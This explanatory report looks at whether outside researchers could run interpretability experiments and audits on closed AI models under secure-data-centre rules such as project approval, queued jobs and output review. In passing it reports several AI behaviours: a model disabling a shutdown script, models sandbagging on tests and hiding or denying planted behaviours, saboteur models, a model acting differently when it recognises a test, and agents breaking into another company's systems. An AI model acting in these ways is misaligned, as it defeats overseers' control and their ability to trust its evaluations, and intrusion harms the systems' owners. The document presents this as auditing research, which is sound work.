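# Exploratory interpretability research under project approval, queued jobs and output review

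## How secure data centres work and what interpretability researchers do

A secure data centre is a controlled facility where approved researchers analyse confidential data that may not leave it. Hospitals, tax authorities and statistics offices hold records that could answer many research questions, but they cannot hand them out, so they let researchers work on them inside such a facility. Other names for these facilities include trusted research environment, secure data environment and research data centre. The custodian is the body that holds the data and decides who may use them.

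Interpretability is the study of an AI model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. Researchers can do it freely on models with downloadable weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The developers of the most capable models keep the weights secret, and several groups have proposed that outsiders study those models in secure data centres, much as they now study medical or tax records. Whether that would work depends partly on how quickly researchers could move from one experiment to the next. A secure data centre approves a project's purpose first and checks the results afterwards, while interpretability researchers tend to run many small experiments and choose each one after seeing the last one's results.

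### One project's path through a secure data centre

*Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* (Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 operators of such facilities and gives a simple example of what they allow. A researcher receives a table with the age, medication and hospital admissions of 5,000 people. She may publish the finding that patients over 60 who take a certain drug go into hospital with heart problems less often, but no individual patient's row ever leaves the facility.

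The researcher has to apply before she can see the table. *UKDS SecureLab* (2023) sets out the four parts of an application to SecureLab, the UK Data Service's secure facility. She describes the project. She signs an agreement, which must be countersigned by someone who can accept legal responsibility for her whole organisation (usually not a head of department). She takes a course on handling confidential data, and technicians check the office computer she will connect from. Staff then screen the proposal for completeness, public benefit and feasibility, and pass it to the data's owner, who can approve it, decline it or send it back with queries. Project approval is permission to use confidential material for one stated purpose, given before work starts, and it can take months to get.

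The stated purpose has to be fairly specific. OpenSAFELY, for example, is a platform for analysing the health records of over 58 million people in England. According to the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), applicants state the questions they hope to answer, why they need the platform, the methods they will use and the outputs they expect. These answers, given before the researcher sees any data, determine which of the linked datasets the project may use.

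Staff next prepare the data. The operators Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed generally replace patient identifiers with pseudonyms, often different ones for each project so that nobody can join two projects' tables. They also make details less precise, for example by reducing a date of birth to a year. One facility has an outside organisation measure the remaining risk using k, the size of the smallest group of people who share a combination of identifying characteristics. If a table sorts patients by age and gender and its smallest group has four people, k is 4. Wider age bands raise k but make the data less detailed.

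The researcher then runs her analysis and requests each file she wants to take out. This starts output review, in which reviewers check that the results reveal nothing confidential before releasing them. Reviewers usually want every figure in a table or graph to be based on at least five to ten people. At OpenSAFELY, two trained checkers look at each output independently, and the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) lists three possible verdicts: approve, approve subject to change, and reject. If a table needs a correction, the researcher fixes it and resubmits it. Project members can download approved files from a website. Review can take days, and most projects need it more than once. OpenSAFELY's *Analysis workflow* ends with an instruction to repeat the earlier steps as necessary.

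### The Five Safes

Many custodians organise these controls under the Five Safes framework, which began as a description of a data laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics. The questions in the table below come from the framework's website, *The Five Safes*. The controls come from a review of UK social science facilities by the data-access specialist Felix Ritchie (2024), in *Data holder perspectives*.

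| Dimension | Question for the custodian | Usual control in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use appropriate, lawful, ethical and sensible? | A panel reviews the proposal |
| Safe people | Will the users handle the data appropriately? | Compulsory training and background checks |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit misuse and mistakes? | The UK Statistics Authority oversees accreditation |
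| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | Depends on what the project needs |
| Safe outputs | Do the results give anything away? | Trained staff check what leaves |

A custodian has to judge the five together, because a tighter control in one place can make up for a looser one elsewhere. For example, the Office for National Statistics accepts the risk that a researcher at home might work in an unsuitable setting, and in return asks her employer for additional commitments, which are a control on people (Ritchie, 2024, *Home and remote access*). Such trade-offs matter to anyone who wants to speed up the cycle without weakening protection overall.

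### Who sees a result first

The stage at which review happens matters a great deal for exploratory work. On a secure desktop, the researcher logs in to the custodian's machines and works as if the data were on her own computer, but she receives only an image of the screen. If she dislikes an analysis, she can run another a minute later, because a reviewer looks only at what she asks to export.

Under remote execution, the researcher sends code to the custodian without entering the secure environment. The custodian's machines run the code, and she sees only the results that the custodian returns. The Hungarian Central Statistical Office offers this service, described in *Remote execution*. *Code-to-data (one data provider)*, Utrecht University's guidance for its researchers, calls the desktop "Tinker" and remote execution "Blind".

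Remote execution saves the researcher a journey, but it is hard for both researchers and staff when the work is uncertain. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a handbook chapter for national statistics offices, explains that staff check the script before they run it and the output afterwards. Analysts often go through several scripts before they find a model that fits, and the office has to check them all because it cannot know in advance which one will matter. A typing error can also use up a round of checking, unless the custodian supplies a fake dataset with the same structure for practice.

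Some facilities mix the two. The research data centre of Germany's Institute for Employment Research runs a job system with two modes, which FDZ-IAB's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission Application)* describes. In the mode for internal use, jobs start automatically, a program censors the results where necessary, and researchers can read them on screen but may not copy them. The system blocks some commands. Researchers use the other mode for results they plan to present or publish, and staff review those files before researchers can download them. OpenSAFELY also mixes the two. Ritchie classes it as the UK's only remote job server, but according to the platform's documentation, researchers look at their results inside the secure zone before they request release. They see summary results there, but never a patient's record. Whether a person has to act before a researcher sees each new result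 therefore matters more than the facility's label.

### What interpretability researchers do

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights, which determine the arithmetic, stay the same once training ends. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a common pattern in research on model internals, in which researchers insert their own code between the model's computing steps to read or change the activations.

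A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from another model's activations, such as whether that model's reply is a lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie-detecting probes on four open models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 to 3,000 example transcripts for each. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

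Activation patching tests whether the activations at one place in a model affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activations at that place from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes.

Steering means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour in one direction, such as towards refusing requests. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the researcher has some evidence that she understood what the pattern does.

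A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a very large number of activations. It rewrites each activation as a mixture of a few "features" from a long list. Many features match something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Researchers use the list to find candidates for closer study.

Researchers combine these methods in an order that depends on what they find. In a small example of an intervention, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons (single numbers among the activations) in one layer to a high value. The model's output then had the opposite meaning, for example with "lie" in place of "truth". The finished experiment takes a few lines of code. The investigation below is invented but ordinary, and shows one way a researcher might pick out three neurons from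 thousands.

She first trains a probe at every layer to separate true statements from false ones, and the probe about halfway up does best. It fails on sentences containing the word "not", because it had fitted the wording of her examples. She rewrites the examples and trains again, and this time a different layer does best. At that layer she patches activations from a true statement into a false one. Patching the early words changes nothing and patching the last word flips the answer, so she searches the neurons at the last word and finds three that account for most of the effect. When she sets them high, the model writes "lie" instead of "truth". On prompts that have nothing to do with honesty, it also writes "cold" instead of "hot". The neurons seem to produce opposites generally, so her original question is still open.

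Almost every experiment in that story is a dependent step, meaning that she could not have designed it until she had seen the previous result. None of them needs much computing on a model of this size. But an application for the project would have described a study of truthfulness, and the experiment that overturned the finding was about temperature.

### Why the weights stay with the developer

She could do all this at her own desk because Meta lets people download the model. Outside evaluators of the leading closed models often get only black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the ability to send queries and examine the outputs. The methods above need white-box access, meaning access to internals such as activations, weights or gradients (measures of how the output would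 shift if an internal number changed).

Developers have commercial reasons to refuse deeper access. It risks exposing trade secrets and personal information, as Goyal and colleagues note, and anyone who copies the weights has the whole product. Refusing can also protect the public, because people who hold a model's weights can strip its safeguards fairly easily, and nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, raises this concern repeatedly. Charnock and colleagues point out that even partial access, such as seeing the probabilities a model assigns to words, can be enough for an outsider to work out details of its size and architecture.

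Refusing access to a model's weights hinders model audits, in which someone other than the model's builders investigates whether it has dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team also had the training data, access to the weights may not fully explain the result, but it helps show why auditors want to look inside the model.

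Developers could let outside researchers study a model without handing it over by using the same two arrangements as data custodians, remote execution and secure rooms. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, suggested a form of remote execution in which a researcher would upload an interpretability tool and the developer would run it and send back the results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, discuss a version in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model, much as health researchers practise on dummy data, and then submit them to run on the real one. They also propose a secure room at the developer's premises, where auditors would have unrestricted white-box access. They expect the room to be more flexible and efficient than a remote interface, though auditors would have to travel.

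Some of the necessary infrastructure already exists. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a service that runs a researcher's code inside a large shared model and returns the values she asked to save. It hosts open models, so a reviewer would have no secret weights to protect. Closed models would need a reviewer, whose job would differ from checking tables for small groups. Casper and colleagues argue that a small subset of the weights would probably be safe to share, whereas the product of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the model. Trained probes and sparse autoencoders are also files of learned numbers, and existing reviewers are wary of such files because anyone can hide data in them. Eight of the 22 operators in the study by Kavianpour and colleagues forbid the export of AI models altogether.

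*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place. One recent case shows the kind of access outsiders may get instead. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers from the evaluator METR carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, as Goyal and colleagues recount. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. This was an incident inquiry with no interpretability experiments that anyone has described, but its terms resembled those a data custodian sets, with a fixed purpose, work on the custodian's premises and a review of whatever leaves.

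Whether interpretability research could work under these conditions depends on how many iterations it needs and how many the cycle of approval, running and review allows in the time available. The number needed depends mostly on how many steps between the first question and a usable answer rely on the results of earlier steps.

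## Estimating how much iteration an interpretability project or audit needs

Before applying for access, a researcher needs to estimate the longest chain of dependent steps in her project, because she must wait for the results of each step before designing the next. If she can write 200 experiments in advance, she can submit them together and wait once, whereas five experiments that each depend on the last require five waits. The total number of experiments affects her computing bill and the reviewers' workload, but has much less effect on how often she waits.

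Researchers rarely publish the length of that chain, but she can estimate it roughly from published advice on how fast to work, short histories of projects and the results of timed audits.

### Where the dependent steps fall

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides a project into four stages. During ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. During exploration, she may have no hypothesis and tries things to find out which questions are worth asking. Understanding begins when she can write down a specific hypothesis and has some idea what evidence would count for or against it. During distillation, she reduces her findings to a few claims, collects enough evidence to persuade a sceptic, and writes up the work.

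Most dependent steps fall in exploration. A researcher who does not yet know her question cannot list her experiments, and Nanda thinks people often spend more than half of a project working out what is happening and what their plan is. The understanding stage is easier to schedule. If she suspects that a model stores a summary of the user's request at one position, she can list the other explanations for what she has seen, write a test for each, and run the tests in parallel. Distillation consists largely of repeats, sanity checks and comparisons with simpler methods, most of which she can also specify in advance. The stages overlap, however. She goes back to exploring after an odd result, and people often notice a missing experiment only when they start writing.

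Nanda's rule for exploration is to gain as much information as possible per unit of time. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick, and stopping to think of alternatives before running anything that takes more than half an hour. He advises changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and considers it reasonable to pick another problem after two or three dead ends. At one plot every five minutes, a researcher would see 24 plots in two hours. She could have requested some of them together, so she would need fewer than 24 rounds of requests, but the advice still depends on results arriving within minutes. If each result took a day, the rule would still apply, but she would learn most per day by submitting a large and varied batch.

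He also sorts research skills by how soon a learner finds out whether she did well. She finds out within minutes or hours when she writes, runs and debugs an experiment or interprets a single result. Learning to explore without getting stuck takes days. Finding out whether she chose the right next experiment, or should have dropped a direction earlier, takes weeks, and finding out whether her research ideas are any good takes months. These are learning times, not the durations of experiments, but they show where a slow facility would hurt. Having to wait two days instead of two minutes to discover a typing error would slow her down a lot, but two extra days would hardly matter when she is finding out that a whole direction was a mistake.

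### Putting a limit on exploration

Exploration has no fixed number of steps, so the researcher has to set a limit herself. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of method from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends that she fix a period in advance and follow her curiosity within it. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working. Every few days the researcher should ask what the main idea is and whether she has found anything interesting. If the period ends without a result, she may extend it once, again for a fixed time. The team warns that without such limits she can lose many months.

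At the end of the period she looks for a proxy task, an objective test that gives feedback on progress towards the real goal. For example, she may believe she has found the pattern of activations that represents "I am being tested". A good test is to predict that steering with the pattern will change how often the model attempts blackmail in a staged scenario, and then check. This is better evidence than showing that the pattern appears on text about tests, which Google DeepMind considers fairly weak. If she can't find a proxy task after a real effort, the team advises stopping.

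In a secure facility, the length of each round limits how many fit in the exploratory period. Two working weeks allow ten rounds if each takes a day, and two if each takes a week. The validation at the end usually takes one or two rounds, and the researcher can describe it fairly well once she has a hypothesis. The prediction is also convenient to export, since it comes down to a few numbers about behaviour.

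The projects Google DeepMind describes vary a lot in how many steps they took. In one of the shortest, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and was warned that the machine would shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and came to think instead that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they reworded the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The investigation needed two steps after the first observation, and neither involved activations.

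Another project compared a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, with the base model it came from. The researchers first measured, word by word, where the two models' predictions differed. The large differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. They then had the base model continue from "Wait" and found that it was decent at correcting itself. Perhaps the base model already had the ability but did not use it at the right times. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to go back. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

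That history contains three rounds of experiments, each dependent on the one before. The true number was probably higher, because the team calls its account stylised, and tidy accounts leave out dead ends. In a different project, on controlling what a model learns from flawed training data, the researchers tried several failed methods and several datasets before finding a combination that worked. Estimates based on published histories should therefore include an allowance for unreported attempts.

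A third project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to that character. They arrived at objective tests only after that, such as whether steering along the direction makes the model harder to trick. A strict two-week limit would have ended this project early, and Google DeepMind concede that insisting on a proxy task from the start might have led nowhere. They think the group could explore without a clear goal because it had unusually good judgement and was among the first to look inside new models. An outside researcher given access to a closed model's internals would presumably also be among the first to look inside it, which is some reason to allow her a longer exploratory period than usual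 and to expect her best questions to come up after she has started.

### How far a timed audit got

An audit usually starts with a clearer question than a research project does, and it has a deadline. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit run under controlled conditions at the UK AI Security Institute with partners. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do during a test so that evaluators underestimate it. A red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three that were harmless, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were which. The blue team received the weights, so it had no queue or output review.

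The first phase allowed 160 person-hours, or about 40 to 53 hours each. The blue team read transcripts of the models' answers, tried many different prompts and trained probes for deception, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that only Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was fit for release. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on one correct solution to a test and checked whether its score on the test jumped. This exposed Cedar, and they ended with two of the five classified correctly.

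That final score is fragile. To count as correct, the team had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and a harmless model at most 50%. Their final estimate was 49% for both Oak, the other sandbagger, and Maple, a harmless model. They were therefore scored as right about Maple and wrong about Oak, which they had identified correctly in the first phase. With one blue team and so few models, the game cannot give a reliable success rate for such audits.

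It is more useful for seeing what the team did not have time to do. They had to judge 21 combinations of model and test. They trained no model on the test where Oak was sandbagging, a set of computer security challenges, because they did not have time to write the code for training on tasks that involve tools. They also did no training on Yew, a harmless model they wrongly suspected. Taylor and colleagues tried both afterwards and concluded that the results would probably have corrected both mistakes, bringing the total to four correct out of five.

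None of those missing experiments had to wait for an earlier result. The team could have specified training runs for all 21 combinations on the first day of the second phase if the code had been ready. They needed more people or more preparation, and a faster cycle would have helped only a little. They had a similar problem in the first phase, when they had so many combinations of prompt, model and test that they struggled to repeat each one enough times to trust the results.

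Probe scores for deception were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model, so the correct answer was available in the first phase. The blue team did not trust it because they were unsure whether the probes had learned to detect deception, and harmless habits of speech set off the probes on other models. Taylor and colleagues think that a closer study of which words made the probes fire could have raised the team's confidence, though probably not to certainty. In this kind of follow-up, each step depends on the one before. The auditor looks at the words, suspects a cause, builds a comparison to rule it out, and looks again.

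The team looked at sparse autoencoders only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. They found some suspicious features, but it is unclear whether a team without the answers could have used these features to avoid accusing harmless models. The audit included a wide set of tests that could have run at the same time, as well as a narrower investigation that had to be done step by step.

### What automated audits add

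Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can use them to measure which tools help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, and denies it when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,600 investigations.

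Each audit ended when the agent had written 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), excluding tool output. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The token limit does not measure how many steps the agent took. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues mention that agents often use a helpful tool only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary conversation. They consider this too few, so it is not a good estimate of how many uses an audit needs.

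With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The three best sets of tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The best set has the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it hides as an assistant.

With these tools, a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, the target answered them all, and the agent received the whole set. When the agent had the same three techniques but had to write each prompt itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. So the improvement came from sending a wide batch of well-chosen prompts, which a researcher can still do when each round takes a long time.

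White-box tools did worse on the whole. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. One tool, which steered the target towards honesty, was harmful overall because the steered models confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

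This is good evidence that not every audit needs rapid white-box work. It is weaker evidence that such work would not help, because the benchmark hardly tested it. Three of the five white-box tools, including the sparse autoencoder, took no instructions from the agent and returned readings from 50 fixed prompts, so the agent could not see activations on prompts it chose itself. A custodian could produce readings like these in a single job.

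Even so, they sometimes helped a great deal. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder's list of features, several of which concerned AI governance, because the list gave it topics to ask about. With a batched black-box tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16. The sparse autoencoder runs began with one white-box reading, and all the dependent steps after it were ordinary questions to the model.

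Sheshadri and colleagues had to iterate a lot before any of this started. The raw output of the white-box tools was too long and noisy for an agent to use, so they tried several stages of filtering on a separate group of 12 models and compared many settings. An outside auditor could do the same on open models before entering the secure facility.

Results from Anthropic are more favourable to white-box methods. In July 2025 the company reported on an agent that played the hidden-objective game mentioned earlier, which three of four human teams had won. A single agent tended to fixate on its first idea and won 13% of the time. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to winning. The two sets of results are hard to compare, because Anthropic gave its agent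 the training data and had developed the agent on the same game, which may have inflated its win rate. Still, AuditBench alone is not enough evidence that an auditor can do without access to a model's internals.

The improvement from 13% to 42% also affects the estimate of rounds. One long chain of steps can go wrong early and never recover. Several shorter chains from different starting points use more compute but don't add waiting time, so a researcher who expects slow turnaround has good reason to prefer them.

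Anthropic tested two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, and in 88% of runs its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour, and it found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Both can run largely as batches, although a person has to read the worrying conversations afterwards.

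*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare timing for a developer's own methods, from a test of a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. One researcher then had two hours to decide which of five models would sabotage the company's work, and he classified all five correctly. The agent's overall report had identified only one of the three saboteurs, and he found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A single large batch of transcripts was enough in this test, but the two hours exclude the agent's running time, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

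Other problems do need access to the model's internals, and some trial and error. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its usual tests found no misaligned behaviour, so an auditor who saw only the model's replies would have reported a rate of zero. But the model had become good at recognising tests. Google DeepMind recount that when a team at Anthropic subtracted the pattern of activations for "this is a test", the rate rose to about 8%. Several of the patterns the team tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not change what it did, so they had to keep trying others.

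### Counting the longest chain

The researcher can make her estimate in an afternoon. She lists each question the project has to answer and the experiment that would answer it. Next to each experiment, she notes which earlier results she must see before she can write the code. Then she finds the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before it, and counts the experiments in that chain. The project needs at least that many rounds, however many experiments she runs in each.

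People are likely to get the second step wrong. An experiment that uses an earlier result does not always have to wait for it. If there are only a few dozen possible results, the researcher can run the next experiment for each of them and ignore the runs she turns out not to need. A program can also make the choice for her, for example by picking the layer where a probe scored highest and continuing from there.

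In the invented study of truthfulness described earlier, the researcher took six rounds because she chose each experiment as she went along. With more planning, she could have done the same experiments in three.

| Experiment | What she must know first | Round, choosing as she goes | Round, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe at every layer | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Train again on reworded examples | That the first probe fails on "not" | 2 | 1, if she includes such sentences from the start |
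| Patch activations | Which layer to use | 3 | 1, if she patches every layer |
| Search for the neurons responsible | Which layer and word matter | 4 | 2 |
| Set the neurons high | Which neurons they are | 5 | 3 |
| Try them on unrelated prompts | That they affect honesty | 6 | 3, if she adds the prompts as a routine check |

Planning ahead can require many more runs. If the model has 32 layers and the sentence has ten words, patching everywhere takes 320 runs instead of ten. That takes little compute on a small model, but it may take a lot on a very large one, and it could give the reviewers much more to check. The right-hand column also relies on hindsight. Sentences with "not" are an obvious addition to a test of truthfulness, but she would have included prompts about temperature, and so caught the problem, only if she made a habit of adding unrelated prompts.

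The count from the sheet of paper is therefore a minimum, and she should add two allowances. One is for mistakes in the code, which she can reduce by rehearsing on an open model. The other is for exploration, where she has to choose a number of rounds and accept it as a limit, as with the two-week period. A plan might have three rounds she can describe, one for mistakes and five for exploration, for a total of nine. If the exploratory part is much larger than the rest, the project is poorly suited to any arrangement where she waits days for each result.

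The same sheet would look quite different for the second phase of the sandbagging audit, whose 21 training runs belong in a single round. A second round could check whether harmless models improve just as much from the same training, and a third could follow up whatever remained unclear. Under that plan, having the code ready and enough computing power would matter more than turnaround time. An auditor who intended to rely on the probes would have to add a round for each alternative explanation she could not foresee.

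None of the studies described here measured the longest chain directly, so any estimate is a judgement. An auditor can improve hers with a trial run on a model with a known problem. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models and Taylor and colleagues have released theirs, so she can do this without applying to anyone. If she logs each experiment along with the earlier result that prompted it, she can count the steps in the longest chain afterwards. The log will probably also include experiments she could not have named on the first day, which are the hardest to describe in an application for project approval.

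## Getting approval when the question is not yet known

A researcher has to get her project approved before she can access any confidential material, so she has to describe her work when she knows least about it. This is mostly a chore if her study has a settled hypothesis, but it is an obstacle to exploratory work because the application has fields she can't fill in both truthfully and in detail.

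### What an applicant has to write

Sixteen US statistical agencies and units share one application form, and NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) lists its fields. The applicant states a research question, writes an abstract that includes the hypotheses she will test, and explains why public data would not be enough. She should describe her method in 3 to 10 pages, which may include the equations she plans to estimate, the sample sizes and the outcomes she expects. She also submits a separate document of 2 to 15 pages describing the output she will want to take away, and some agencies require blank versions of the tables. She names the journals she hopes to publish in. Five of the agencies also ask how the project will benefit them.

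European law has similar requirements. The European Union's regulation on a European Health Data Space will open health records across the member states to researchers. Under Article 67, applicants must explain in detail how they will use the records and what benefit they expect, and describe the tools and computing resources they need.

A researcher's application still binds her after it is approved. At the US National Center for Health Statistics, staff will not release output that the approved application did not describe, according to the center's *Application Review and Committee Decision*. To add a missing variable or modify the output she requested, she can update the application and get a quicker review. If she changes her research question, she has to submit a new application, which goes through the full process.

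An interpretability researcher could answer much of this honestly. She knows who will do the work, which model she wants to study, why an open model would not be enough, and which methods she is likely to use. But she can't yet give the hypotheses, the order of the experiments or the layout of the results tables, because, as in the invented study of truthfulness, these depend on results she has not seen.

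She could guess, then ask for amendments whenever the guess proves wrong. Or she could propose only experiments whose results she can roughly foresee, which would waste much of the value of access to a model that few outsiders have seen. Researchers who study social media face the same circular problem. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), citing Botero Arcila and colleagues, warns that people who are refused broad access to a platform's data may not know enough to specify which data they want.

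The UK's Office for National Statistics has offered a separate route for "exploratory projects", but its staff proposed withdrawing it in December 2025. Panel members agreed that the current system was inefficient, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025). They suggested that researchers could test feasibility on synthetic data, or get quick summary tables showing whether a dataset was large enough. They also noted low demand for the route, but this is weak evidence that nobody needs one, because the rules barred researchers from publishing anything from an exploratory project. The panel itself also wondered whether some exploratory work would be left without a route to access.

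### How long approval takes

Waiting times in the UK range from a week to six months, according to *Forms and process* (Ritchie, 2024). Ritchie wrote the paper for a two-year review of UK data services and gives the range as a summary of its findings, without a breakdown by custodian.

Better figures have appeared since. The Office for National Statistics publishes quarterly timings for its secure data centre, the Secure Research Service (ONS, 2026). NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives average review times for the shared US form.

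| What the custodian timed | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ONS: submission to approval | October 2025 to September 2026 | Median 50 working days, mean 56 |
| ONS: the same, leaving out time spent with the researcher | October 2025 to September 2026 | Median 33 working days, mean 35 |
| ONS: approval to data being available | October 2025 to September 2026 | Median 17 working days, mean 33 |
| US: review by one agency | 2025 | Mean 53 calendar days |
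| US: review by several agencies | 2025 | Mean 129 calendar days |
| US: review that also needs outside approval, for example from a state government | December 2022 to December 2025 | Mean 196 calendar days |

At ONS the two means add up to 89 working days, or about 18 weeks from submission to usable data for an average project. The panel that gives final approval accounts for very little of this. Its average review took 19 working days in 2021 and 1.75 in 2025, as its chair, Paul Boyle, reports in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*. Most of the remaining time goes on checks for completeness, feasibility and ethics, approval by the department that owns the data, and exchanging questions and answers with the researcher. A developer that wanted to speed up approval for outside researchers would therefore need to look at every team involved in the decision, not only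 the final approver.

The US averages are within the official limits of 12 weeks for one agency and 24 weeks for several, but they cover only the review of the project. The National Center for Health Statistics tells applicants to expect 8 to 12 weeks. At the Census Bureau, a researcher also needs a background investigation, and she can submit the paperwork only after the bureau has approved her project. The bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* advises her to allow at least 3 to 4 months for this clearance. If the project review takes the full 12 weeks, she will wait about six or seven months before she can start. ONS lets researchers apply for personal accreditation while the project application is under way, so the two waits overlap.

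A custodian may also stop accepting work. Four US agencies paused reviews, postponed application windows or withdrew datasets in 2025, and the National Center for Education Statistics was still turning away new applications in June 2026.

Health data tend to take longer. *ReLEAF* (2026), a proposal for sharing sensitive data, cites a 2021 paper for access times of 8 to 15 months at three UK health-data providers. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* reports that approval and access took 1 to 12 months, depending on the country, in a pilot for the European Health Data Space. French researchers had to satisfy two committees, one after the other. Finnish researchers already had the datasets from earlier work on COVID-19 but needed a new authorisation to reuse them. The Finnish case is more worrying for exploratory work because neither the researchers nor the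 data had changed.

Researchers' own impressions are more pessimistic than most of these figures. *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025) found that many users of UK secure data centres believed that getting access takes more than 12 months. This is a perception, and Welpton adds that respondents often did not understand the whole process or know how long each part should take. The perception still matters if it discourages people from applying.

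### Deadlines set by law

Some legislators have responded by limiting the wait. Under the European Health Data Space, the national body that handles applications must decide within three months of receiving a complete one, and can extend this by another three. It then requests the records from whoever holds them and must make them available within two months of receiving them. A permit can last up to ten years. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327*, the regulation applies from 26 March 2027, and parts of it only from 26 March 2029, so nobody yet knows whether the authorities will meet these deadlines.

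The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a closer parallel to the case of an AI developer, because a private company holds the data and may not want outsiders to study it. Article 40 lets vetted researchers obtain non-public data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. Under detailed rules the EU published in October 2025, the regulator can take longer in justified cases if it gives reasons and a new date. Once the company receives a request, it has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create a significant vulnerability.

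Early experience has not been encouraging. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one team reports that it applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and was refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The application had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of the team's status as vetted researchers and of its security arrangements. Two team members had taken part in a pilot that discussed these procedures at length. In May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, regulators and platforms were still meeting to prepare for the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A legal deadline limits the wait for a decision, but a researcher who is refused has to start again.

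### What a narrow scope costs

Waiting once for approval might be tolerable if the researcher could then follow her results wherever they led. But Ritchie describes some projects scoped so tightly that any additional analysis needs a full new application, and the analysis does not get done. Ritchie also reports that PhD students are advised to avoid certain types of analysis, and that researchers on short contracts, for example for the government, turn down work because the approval would arrive too late.

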